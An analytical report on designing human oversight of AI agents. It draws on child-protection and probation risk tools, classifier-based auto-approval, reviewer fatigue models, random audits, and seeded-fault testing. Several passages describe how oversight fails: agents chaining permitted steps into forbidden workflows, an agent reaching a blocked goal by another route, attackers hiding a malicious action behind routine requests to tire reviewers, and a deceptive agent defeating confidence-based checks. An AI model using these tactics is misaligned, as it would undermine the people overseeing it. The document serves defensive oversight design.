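Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, disclose that they helped to build the tool. Other studies have found similar results. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) summarises a second evaluation, which found smaller racial differences after the county introduced the tool. The county also made related changes to policy and practice, so the tool may not explain the whole reduction. A randomised trial of a similar model in Colorado avoids that problem. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that giving workers there access to the score reduced both racial disparities and the number of children hospitalised for injuries.

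### The critics' case

*How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023), by the human rights data group HRDAG, stresses that a wrong "high risk" label can lead to a child's removal and a long fight to get the child back. The family advocacy group NCCPR (2019) argues that such models produce enormous numbers of false alarms. The county's defenders can reply that screeners opened many unnecessary investigations before the tool existed and open slightly fewer now. That is a good argument for preferring the tool to the old system, but it does not lessen the harm to families the county still investigates for no reason.

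NCCPR accepts that the racial gap in opening cases narrowed, but objects that a gap can close because the county investigates more White families, which does nothing for Black families. Rittenhouse and colleagues' results partly support this objection, since the tool seems to have added a disproportionate number of high-risk White families to the investigations. But the results also suggest that a child was in danger in many of these families, and that mistakes became less common for Black families too.

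Another dispute is about what to compare the tool with. Some researchers calculated that racial disparities would grow if the county followed the scores without human judgement. City Journal's *Big Data Can Save Kids* replies that the county never uses the tool that way. Screeners do seem to exercise judgement. When a technical fault made some scores wrong, they were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones. But most of the reduction in disparities came from high-scoring families, for whom the tool sets the default and a supervisor has to approve any exception, so the tool's defenders can't credit the default with the benefits and also treat the score as merely advice.

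ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* argues that technical design choices can amount to policy decisions. The choice of what to predict is a clear example. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* says that the score estimates the likelihood of harm to a child within two years, but the model predicts removal by a court. If past removals were biased, the model can learn the bias even without using race. The page also cites an independent ethical review, which found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches. Greater accuracy helps justify using a model, but it does less to justify the choice of what to predict.

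### The two errors

A threshold can produce false negatives, which are dangerous cases that fall below it, and false positives, which are harmless cases that fall above it. With the same scores, lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but adds false positives, and raising it does the opposite.

Philadelphia had to decide how many cases to treat as high risk when it began scoring every new probation case in 2009. Barnes and Hyatt (2012), in *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending*, explain that the department decided it could handle about 15% of its caseload as high risk. The threshold therefore reflected how many officers it had as well as how dangerous people were. In the data used to build it, the latest model produced 11,700 false positives for high risk and 4,468 false negatives, or about 2.6 to one. The department's leaders chose that ratio because they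 considered it worse to miss a future serious offender than to supervise someone else too closely.

Invented numbers make the trade-off easier to see. Suppose an agency has 1,000 cases, and 50 of them will end in serious harm without close supervision. Each case above the risk threshold gets an hour a week from an officer who has 25.2 usable hours a week.

| Cases supervised closely | Number | Dangerous cases included | False positives | False negatives | Officers needed |
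|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 18 or above | 100 | 25 | 75 | 25 | 4 |
| Score 13 or above | 400 | 42 | 358 | 8 | 16 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 0 | 40 |

Lowering the threshold from 18 to 13 identifies 17 additional dangerous cases, but it also adds 283 false positives and requires 12 more officers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on three things the score doesn't measure: how bad the harm is, how heavily close supervision burdens people who don't need it, and how often supervision prevents the harm.

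If the agency lowers the threshold to 13 but has only eight officers for these cases, each case will get half an hour a week instead of an hour. The table will still show eight false negatives, but officers will have half the planned time to notice danger in the other 42.

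## Choosing which agent actions a person reviews

An AI agent can take thousands of actions a day, so a company has to decide which few a person reviews. A fixed rule can require approval for certain kinds of action, such as deleting data or spending money. A model can give every action a risk score and escalate those above a threshold. The company can also pick actions at random and audit them.

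| Method | What reaches a person | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Every action of a listed kind, including ones that look routine | Harmful actions of a kind nobody listed |
| Risk score | Suspicious actions, whether or not anyone listed them | Harmful actions that the model scores as safe |
| Random audit | A fair sample of everything, including faults nobody expected | Most of the rare faults |

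A person who reviews a harmful action may still approve it. How often that happens depends partly on how many other requests the person has had to handle.

### Fixed rules

A rule that requires approval before every deletion is easy to explain and test. It works the same way every time, and it doesn't depend on a model correctly judging which deletions are dangerous.

Its main weakness is that it considers one action at a time. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, gives the example of an agent that reads a secret, writes it to a public file and then publishes the file. Each step may be permitted even though the combination shouldn't be. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) therefore tests approval requests that show how an action would combine with what the agent has already done.

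A rule also fails when a command doesn't reveal its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The paper analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. A rule that requires approval for too many actions can therefore fail to protect users because they turn it off.

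*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of deciding which actions a person reviews, in a study of 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and sent the rest, including all seven unrequested ones, to the person. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

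The people who decided on every action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones. Those helped by the model blocked 54%, and those with rules blocked 40%. The difference between the model and rules groups was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The rules did badly because most of them left the decision to a person. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that these rules sent them for review. The "never" rules blocked all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered.

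It is less clear why people with rules approved more of these requests than the 40% approved by people who saw every action. Part of the reason may be that the most cautious people chose "never" and so received no requests. That alone can't explain the size of the gap, because 31 of the 35 people chose "ask" for spending money, and 61% of them approved the lounge pass, compared with 32% of those who decided every action. Yan also added people to the rules group after the original random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable. Still, if an agent never has a good reason to do something, a company should forbid it and keep approval requests for actions that are sometimes right.

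A company may also want to drop a review rule because people always approve the requests it triggers. Turan suggests using records of approvals and refusals to adjust what a system escalates. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from fatigue, habit or pressure to finish. A hundred approvals in a row are therefore weak evidence that the rule is unnecessary. Checking what happened after a sample of those approvals would be a better test.

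### Risk scores

A risk score can flag a dangerous action even if nobody thought to list that kind of action in advance. As in the Philadelphia probation trial, a model produces the score, and what happens next depends on whether the score is above a threshold.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar "auto mode". According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a classifier checks each action and is designed to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, the agent usually finds a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system returns to manual approval. According to Anthropic's engineering account, a separate check scans what the agent reads, such as web pages, for planted instructions.

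This design sends most blocked actions back to the agent, which saves the user's time, but the agent may then reach the same result by another route. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, watched the agent try something else, and couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit.

Anthropic's test results, as the blog gu-log (2026) reports them, show the usual trade-off between the two kinds of error:

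| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed (of 52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data thefts missed (of 1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts the number of wrongly blocked actions from about 850 to 40 in every 10,000, which makes the system far less annoying to use. But it also lets through more than twice as many overeager actions, those that go beyond what the user wanted. The 17% figure is rough because it rests on only 52 examples, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

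Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says the classifier may miss a risky action when the user's intent is ambiguous or when it has too little information about the environment. For example, a person may know that a database called "test2" holds live customer records. Fixed rules are a good way to use this knowledge, since someone can list the database once and no longer rely on the classifier to recognise it.

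Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as risky. Turan labelled 125 actions by a coding agent, many chosen because they were hard to judge, and had an AI model score the unclear ones. The model could catch every dangerous action only by also escalating nearly every safe one. Turan then had three AI personas label the same actions. The pragmatic one rated 87 safe and the cautious one 45. A better model would not settle that disagreement, so a company has to decide how cautious it wants to be before it can set a threshold for escalation.

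### Why escalating more can catch less

Lowering the threshold sends more actions to a person, and the extra load may make the person less careful. Turan built a simple model of this effect. A reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C reviews. After that, reliability falls by 0.02 with each review until it reaches a floor of 0.2:

reliability of review k = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, k − C))

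With C = 50, the reviewer has a reliability of 1 on the 50th review, 0.8 on the 60th, 0.5 on the 75th and 0.2 from the 90th onwards. Turan applied the model to the 125 actions and varied how many the system escalated:

| Capacity (C) | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
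| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With C = 50, escalating 72% of the 125 actions means 90 reviews, and the reviewer's average reliability is 82%. Escalating all 125 lowers that average to 64%. About 36% of dangerous actions then get through if they are spread evenly through the day, which is close to Turan's 39%.

This result depends on the order of the reviews. The system scored the additional 35 actions as the least risky, and reviewing them would do no harm if they came last. But they arrive among the others, so a routine request early in the day uses up some of the reviewer's attention and leaves less for a dangerous request later.

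In this model, if the reviewer could take the riskiest actions first, escalating more actions would catch slightly more of the dangerous ones, because even an exhausted reviewer still catches a fifth of them. A company can sort its reviews this way when it checks finished work, but it usually can't when agents are waiting for approval. The case for limiting escalation is therefore strongest for approvals.

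An attacker could also exploit a tired reviewer. Suppose C is 25, the system escalates 88% of routine actions, and an attacker hides one malicious action behind 50 routine ones. The reviewer has already handled 44 requests when the malicious one arrives, so reliability has fallen to 0.6 and the attack succeeds 40% of the time. If the system escalates only 26% of routine actions, the reviewer has handled about 13 and always catches the attack. The attacker would then need roughly 100 routine actions to start tiring the reviewer.

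Turan says that the fatigue curve is an assumption and that no human reviewers took part. The result depends on that curve, because escalating every action would be safest if people didn't tire. The data are also limited. One person wrote the labels used to score the system, the other raters were AI personas, and all the results come from the same 125 actions. Turan counts 83 of them as dangerous, a far higher share than in ordinary work. The model is useful for showing how more review could reduce safety, but neither 72% nor any other figure in the table is a sound target for a company.

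### Learning to defer

Turan credits the main ideas to a field of machine learning called learning to defer, which studies when a model should hand a decision to a person. The field builds on work from the 1950s on classifiers that give no answer when their confidence is low. In 2018, Madras and colleagues proposed that the system should also estimate whether the person would do any better, which the earlier approach ignored. In its simplest form, the resulting rule sends a case to the person if the person is at least as likely as the model to get it right.

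Early versions assumed that a person's accuracy never changes and that one person can take any number of cases. Under these assumptions, if one expert was better than everyone else at everything, the best policy was to send that expert every case.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, added limits on each person's workload. Their system, DeCCaF, uses one model to judge each case and another to predict how likely each person is to judge it correctly. It then assigns all the cases together to minimize the expected cost of mistakes while keeping everyone within their limit. It can also give some mistakes a higher cost than others, as when missing a fraud is worse than delaying an honest payment. In tests with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average.

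DeCCaF treats an analyst as equally accurate on the first and last cases of the day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in FALCON, a system described in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their simulated reviewer's accuracy rises during a warm-up period, then falls, slowly at first and then faster, before levelling off. In one example, it starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and ends at 70%.

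Suppose a model has a 75% chance of getting a case right. FALCON's logic would favour sending that case to a fresh reviewer who is right 90% of the time, but not to a tired one who is right 70% of the time. Each review also tires the person, so the system may keep a moderately hard case away from a fresh reviewer to save their attention for harder ones.

FALCON was more accurate than the other methods on four sets of images, whatever share of the work went to the person. But Zhang and colleagues took the shape of the fatigue curve from psychology research and simulated the reviewers. The tests show that a system can make good use of fatigue that follows such a curve, but not that people who check AI agents tire this way.

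The system in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) tracks whether a person's recent answers were correct and sends them fewer cases when they start making mistakes, so no curve has to be chosen in advance. It can measure a person's accuracy only on cases that the person handled and someone later verified. This is a serious obstacle for agent approvals, since few companies check afterward whether each approval was right. Seeded faults could supply the missing information.

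### How quickly real reviewers tire

An Anthropic study provides the closest thing to a measured fatigue curve for agent approvals. In the study, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, and each received a dangerous command among the ordinary requests. According to Hyrax, a website that reported the figures, 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command, while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, but the classifier's rate stayed the same.

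These results support Turan's claim that reviewers get worse, but they don't match Turan's curve, which starts with a perfect reviewer. The testers missed more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh, so fatigue can't explain most of their misses. On these figures, sending people fewer prompts could raise their detection rate from 5% to 17%, which is still very poor.

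Anthropic used the study to support making auto mode the default, so it had a stake in the result. Paid testers may also be less careful than people protecting their own files. Even so, real users could catch dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate of 13.6% and still miss most of them.

What people review may matter as much as how often they review it. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Plans may be rejected more because they are wrong more often than single commands. But a plan also gives the reader a purpose to judge, which a line of code often doesn't, so reviewing one plan carefully may be more useful than quickly approving 50 requests.

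In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people for about seven months as they repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last, while comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over that period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

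Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But the agents received updates during the study, and nobody measured the quality of the agents' code. If the code improved, it was reasonable to approve more of it with fewer comments. So although reviewers' behavior changed, the study doesn't show that they missed more faults.

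Tiredness doesn't always make people approve more. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in which specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning, so the radiologists were raising more false alarms. A tired overseer might likewise start rejecting good work. A company would notice this sooner than missed faults because people would complain.

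None of these studies gives a company a value for C. Anthropic's figures cover only two stages of a session, Yu and colleagues measured approvals without knowing which were mistakes, and the radiologists were doing a different job. A company that wants a fatigue curve for its own overseers will have to measure one by planting faults at different points in the day.

### An automated first reader

Automated checks don't get tired, so a company can have a monitor read every agent action first and send people only the ones it flags. An invented example shows how much review work this saves and what its drawbacks are.

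Suppose agents complete 10,000 runs, 10 of which are bad, and a monitor flags 80% of the bad runs and 2% of the good ones. A person then reviews about 208 runs, 8 bad and about 200 good, which takes about 35 hours at 10 minutes each. If the person recognises 70% of the bad runs they see, they catch an average of 5.6 of the original 10.

Without the monitor, the same person would need 1,667 hours to read every run and would catch 7, assuming they never tired. The monitor therefore removes 98% of the work and loses between one and two bad runs. Changing one part of the system at a time shows where improvement is most valuable:

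| System | Flags | Hours of review | Bad runs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 208 | 35 | 5.6 |
| Monitor flags 90% of bad runs | 209 | 35 | 6.3 |
| Person recognises 90% of bad runs | 208 | 35 | 7.2 |
| Monitor wrongly flags only 0.5% of good runs | 58 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Lower threshold: monitor flags 95% of bad runs and 10% of good ones | 1,009 | 168 | 6.7 |

Cutting the false flags doesn't by itself catch more bad runs, but it frees 25 hours, enough to spend more than half an hour on each remaining flag. The lower threshold catches more bad runs than the original if the person's detection rate stays at 70%, but it requires nearly five times as many reviews. If fatigue from the extra reviews reduces that rate to below 59%, the company will catch fewer bad runs than it did before. At 50%, it would catch 4.8.

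In this example, even a false flag rate of 2% means that only one flag in 26 is real. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the general point that an escalation percentage isn't a usable policy without the expected number of cases for people to review. At the capacity formula's 35 usable minutes an hour, 208 flags would take one overseer about 59 working hours. Because 25 flags in 26 are false, the rare-target effect may also push the overseer's detection rate below 70%.

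The person's detection rate also depends on what they receive with the flag. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends listing what the reviewer must establish before accepting the work and attaching evidence for each point, such as a test result or a replay of what happened. An explanation from the agent counts only if it makes one of those checks possible. The reviewer should also form a judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation. This matters for flags because someone who has just dismissed 25 false ones will be inclined to dismiss the next.

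The monitor should read whole runs where possible. Wang and colleagues analyzed 95 failed runs and judged that independent checkers could have caught most of the failures by reading evidence the agents had ignored. In 31% of the runs, something flagged a problem but no response fixed the underlying error. A company therefore has to decide beforehand who will act on a flag and what they can do. These findings come from reading old logs, so they don't show how well such checkers would work in practice.

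The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so the 80% figure in the example would also need regular retesting.

### How much review a reliability target needs

Instead of choosing a threshold directly, a company can decide how often the final result must be right and work out how much human review that takes. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tried this on audits of hospital records. An agent had to answer questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan, and state how confident it was. Answers below a confidence threshold went to a person. The reliability of the whole system is then

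reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × reviewer's success rate

The researchers tested 16 AI systems on 750 cases. They used half the cases to choose each system's threshold and the other half to check it. To leave a margin, they chose thresholds by aiming five percentage points above the target. A system qualified only if the lower end of its confidence range met the target.

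Without help, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify for a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. For every 1,000 cases, GPT-5.4 therefore required 96 more reviews, which would take 16 hours at 10 minutes each.

The difference comes from how well each system's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. By the formula, about 84% of the Sonnet 5 answers that skipped review were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. If two agents are equally accurate, the one whose confidence better predicts its errors needs less oversight, but an ordinary accuracy score doesn't measure how well confidence predicts errors.

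The exact percentages depend on which thresholds were possible. Some systems used only a few confidence values, so a small change in the target could move a large group of cases into review. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five, and met the target only by sending every case to a person. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 both ended up well above the target, at about 86% and 83%. Sonnet 5 was more reliable than GPT-5.4 with less review, so overshooting the target doesn't explain its advantage.

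A bigger caveat is that no person reviewed anything. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that human review would succeed 90% of the time, however many cases people had to handle. They calculated that Sonnet 5 would still qualify with a success rate as low as 68%, and GPT-5.4 with one as low as 81%. A company can compare these minimums with its own reviewers' results. If its reviewers succeeded only 75% of the time, GPT-5.4 would no longer qualify at the chosen threshold, and sending them more cases might lower their success rate further.

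The method also relies on the agent's own stated confidence. That is reasonable when the main worry is honest mistakes, but it offers little protection against an agent that has been misled or is hiding something, because such an agent may be highly confident or claim to be.

### What random audits can prove

Rules and scores direct reviewers to problems that someone expected, so neither shows how much is going wrong elsewhere. A random audit can estimate this because every run is equally likely to be selected, whether or not it looks suspicious.

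If a person audits n randomly chosen runs and finds no faults, the true fault rate is probably below about 3/n. If the fault rate is p, the chance that all n runs are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, and smaller when p is higher. So 300 clean audits give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs are faulty.

That assumes the auditor never misses a fault. If the auditor's detection rate is d, an audit finds a fault with probability p × d, and the limit becomes

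maximum fault rate ≈ 3 / (n × d)

| Clean audits | Auditor catches every fault | Auditor catches 70% | Auditor catches 39% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4.3% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.14% | 0.26% |

In the 36-person coding experiment, people fixed 39% of the silent defects. An auditor who catches defects at that rate needs more than two and a half times as many clean audits as one who catches every defect to support the same claim. Auditing fewer runs thoroughly, with the full log and time to rerun the work, is often better if it raises the detection rate enough.

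If one fault turns up in n audits, the upper limit on the true fault rate rises to about 4.7/n, so one fault in 300 audits is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.6%.

Random audits are poor at catching rare faults. In the example of the first reader, the monitor left 9,792 runs unflagged, including 2 bad ones. A random audit of 300 of these runs would take 50 hours at 10 minutes each and have a 6% chance of including at least one bad run. If the auditor recognises 70% of bad runs, the chance of finding one is about 4%.

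A clean result also wouldn't prove that the monitor was working well. It would put an upper bound of 1% on the fault rate among unflagged runs, or 1.4% with the weaker auditor, which still allows for 98 or 140 missed runs. A monitor that missed 98 bad runs and flagged 8 would have a detection rate below 8%, yet this audit couldn't reliably distinguish it from one that caught 80%. When faults are this rare, testing a monitor with seeded faults takes much less work than random audits. Random audits are better at revealing common problems that nobody had thought to look for or plant.

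The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If 300 runs all used the same faulty instructions, auditing them would be closer to one test than to 300. For this reason, Chatrath and colleagues recommend treating cases from the same customer or site as a group. The count should also start again when the company changes the agent's model, tools or instructions, because clean audits of the old version are weak evidence about the new one.

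Random audits take up reviewer time that could go to other reviews. Suppose an overseer can carefully review 50 actions a day. Fixed rules might account for 20 of these and high risk scores for another 25, leaving 5 for random audits. At that pace, 300 audits would take 60 working days. Using those five reviews for the actions with the next-highest scores would probably catch more faults this month, but the company would then have no regular check on the actions its model scores as low risk.

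## Setting, testing and enforcing an oversight ratio

Once a company has decided which actions a person reviews, it has to decide how many agents to assign each person. Probation and child protection offer methods for choosing a limit and experience of what happens after an authority imposes one. These are more useful than the fields' well-known figures, such as 50 cases or 12 investigations, which are not sensible limits for AI agents.

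### How agents differ from supervised people

| Difference | Effect on the number of agents per overseer |
|---|---|
| Agents act in seconds | Lowers it |
| Agents can leave full logs | Raises it, if someone or something reads them |
| An overseer can pause or rerun an agent | Raises it |
| Many agents may be copies of one model | Raises it for finding shared faults, lowers it for dealing with them |
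| Agents don't form a relationship with their overseer | Mostly raises it |

A probationer's problems usually develop over days or weeks, so an officer has several chances to notice them. An agent that takes 60 actions an hour can repeat a mistake hundreds of times in a day. Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents fail. A company can make agents wait for approval before irreversible actions, but every approval takes the overseer's time.

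Logs help because software can search thousands of them for a known fault in minutes, and probation officers have nothing similar. Pausing helps because an agent, unlike a family in danger, can wait overnight without harm. Rerunning a task can't reverse a payment, and a clean second run doesn't prove that the first was clean. Reid and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to small changes in wording, and that an agent able to do a task may not do it consistently.

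Copies of one model can all fail together. Suppose 50 agents each have a 2% chance of going wrong on any given day. If their faults are independent, the overseer faces an average of one fault a day and more than three on only about 2% of days. If the fault lies in a model or set of instructions that all 50 share, there are no faults on 98% of days and 50 on the rest. The average is still one a day, but an overseer who can handle only three would be overwhelmed on the days when all 50 agents fail.

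Shared faults are also much easier to find. An overseer who checks 5 of the 50 agents and recognises 40% of faults will catch only 4% of independent ones. If all 50 agents have the same fault, the chance of catching it in at least one of the five checks is 92% (1 − 0.6⁵), and the company can then correct every copy. The 92% assumes each check is a separate 40% chance, so it would be far lower for a fault the overseer doesn't know how to recognise. One person can reasonably oversee many identical agents, provided they can stop all of them at once.

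Supervision can change a probationer's behaviour even when the officer finds no violations, but time spent overseeing an AI agent is wasted unless it leads to a correction. This is a reason to assign more agents to each overseer when the agents rarely make mistakes. Probationers may also admit a relapse to an officer they trust, a source of information that overseers of error-prone agents lack.

These effects vary too much between tasks for anyone to calculate a general ratio from them, so each company has to measure its own.

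### A procedure for choosing the ratio

1. **Fix the unit and the harms.** Decide what counts as one agent, including any helpers it starts, and list the faults that an overseer must catch.
2. **Time real reviews.** Do this when overseers are not busy, so that the times reflect proper checking.
3. **Calculate a ceiling.** The capacity formula gives the number of agents that would fill an overseer's time, and the practical limit is lower because requests form queues.
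4. **Plant seeded faults** while overseers work at several caseloads below the ceiling.
5. **Keep the largest caseload whose detection rate stays above a floor** that the company set before the test.
6. **Weight the caseload by risk,** so that an agent doing dangerous or difficult work counts as more than one.
7. **Repeat the test** when the model, the tools or the task changes.

The mean review time matters more than the median. If nine reviews take 2 minutes each and one takes 22, the median is 2 minutes, but the overseer needs 40 minutes for all ten, a mean of 4 minutes each.

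A company should set the floor, the minimum share of serious faults its overseers must catch, according to how much harm from missed faults it can tolerate. If it expects 20 serious faults a month to reach its overseers and can tolerate missing five, the floor is 75%. It should set the floor before testing, because managers who have seen the results could choose one that their preferred caseload meets. The floor covers only faults that reach a person, so the company must separately check that its escalation thresholds aren't too high.

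Repeating the test matters because a ratio can go out of date. According to the Child Welfare Information Gateway, several American states were already moving from one-off workload studies to regular, automated tracking by 2010. A ratio set for one kind of work also shouldn't be applied to another. Reid and colleagues point out that software can often check a coding agent's output, while a qualified practitioner has to assess legal work.

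### How many seeded faults a test needs

Too few seeded faults will make a bad caseload look acceptable by luck. To compare two caseloads with true detection rates of p₁ and p₂, the number of faults needed at each is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of 80% power and 5% significance. With these, the test will detect a real difference of this size four times in five, and will report a difference one time in 20 when there is none.

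| Detection rates to tell apart | Seeded faults per caseload |
|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 17 |
| 90% and 70% | 59 |
| 90% and 80% | 196 |
| 90% and 85% | 683 |

Planting about 60 faults at each caseload is enough to show that detection has fallen from 90% to 70%, but a fall to 85% would usually go unnoticed. Most companies can accept that limit, because few could plant the 683 faults per caseload needed to detect the smaller fall.

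The formula treats each fault as a separate test. If one person reviews all 60, the result depends as much on that person as on the caseload, so several overseers should work at every caseload, in random order. The faults should also be assigned to caseloads at random, because a caseload that happened to get the easy ones would look safe. Faults can differ in difficulty as much as the silent defects in the 36-person coding experiment did.

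The company also has to count how often overseers reject good work, because a person who rejects everything catches every planted fault. The planted actions must be harmless if someone approves them. For example, approving a fake request to delete a database should have no effect.

### What airports have learned from planted threats

Airports have used seeded faults for decades. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1 to 4% of bags. Screeners press a button when they see a threat and immediately learn whether it was a projection. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose detection rate is too low.

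In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They asked how many projections a screener has to see before the score is a useful measure of that screener's performance. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance.

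| Reliability | Projections needed per screener, first half-year | Projections needed, last half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

Buser and colleagues consider a reliability of 0.7 enough for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8 if a poor score has consequences for the screener. The number of projections needed to reach a given reliability roughly doubled because detection rates rose towards 90%, which left smaller differences between screeners to measure. In the last half-year, no screener saw the 728 projections needed for a reliability of 0.9.

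A company can test whether a caseload is too large by using sixty faults per caseload, spread over several overseers, but it needs roughly 100 to 300 faults per person to judge how well each overseer does the job.

Projection scores did predict how well screeners found real objects. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags, and screeners found 79% of the items. Screeners whose projection scores were one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners did better on projections than in covert tests, so someone who catches 90% of projections will probably catch less than 90% of real threats. A company should likewise assume that its detection rate is somewhat lower for real problems than for seeded ones.

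Part of the gap may arise because some projections look fake. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 screeners searched images that included 600 projections from an airport. About one projection in six looked artificial. Some threats seemed to pass through solid objects, such as the heel of a shoe, but this made no clear difference to detection. Others lay at an odd angle to everything around them, and screeners found these more easily. The researchers estimate that without the badly aligned projections, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. This effect is small, and projecting threats only into moderately full bags would reduce it.

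Familiarity could be a bigger problem. Detection rates rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had come to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, which left many in use for a long time. Overseers of AI agents could similarly learn the signs of planted faults, especially if one engineer writes them all. Using disguised versions of real past faults, and retiring each after a few uses, would make this harder.

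Seeding also changes the detection rate it is meant to measure. One purpose of projections is to counter the rare-target effect by making threats more common. If a company plants faults during a two-week test and then stops, its overseers will probably become less alert, and the test result will overstate their detection rate in normal work. For the result to remain valid, the seeding has to continue at about the rate used in the test.

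A company should also spread planted faults across the shift, because if it tests its overseers only in their first half-hour, it will choose too large a caseload. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of airport screeners with a high workload. Their detection rate fell by 2% after ten minutes, then declined faster the longer they worked. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually changed position about every 20 minutes.

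### Court-ordered limits in New Jersey

A tested ratio is useful only if managers keep to it when work piles up. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets no number, so most companies will have to enforce their own. New Jersey's child protection service shows what enforcement can involve.

Lawyers brought a class action over the service in 1999, and in the early 2000s some of its caseworkers had 100 cases. A settlement in 2006 set caseload limits, and a federal judge appointed the Center for the Study of Social Policy (CSSP), a research organisation, to monitor them. CSSP's *Progress of the New Jersey Department of Children and Families* (2022) gives the limits in their later form:

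- An investigator could have 12 open cases and receive 8 new ones a month.
- A worker providing ongoing services could have 15 families, with no more than 10 children placed away from home.
- An adoption worker could have 15 children.

At least 90% of investigators and 95% of the other two groups had to be within their limits.

Compliance took years. In March 2006, according to the Child Welfare Information Gateway, more than 100 caseworkers had over 30 families each. SORS, the state's Staffing and Oversight Review Subcommittee, recorded that the share of local offices meeting the standard for investigations fell from 65% in December 2006 to 60% in March 2007. The state hired hundreds of workers, and by June 2009 no caseworker had more than 30 families. In the first half of 2022, 96% of investigators were within their limits.

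The results for children were mixed, even though caseloads stayed low:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators within their limits | 99% (June 2021) | 96% (first half of 2022) |
| Investigations that met quality standards | 91% (October 2019) | 81% (October 2021) |
| Children left at home after confirmed abuse or neglect, with another confirmed case within a year | 4.5% (2018) | 3.1% (2020) |
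| Children who went home within a year of entering care and were back in care within another year | 8.6% (entered 2017) | 10.2% (entered 2019) |

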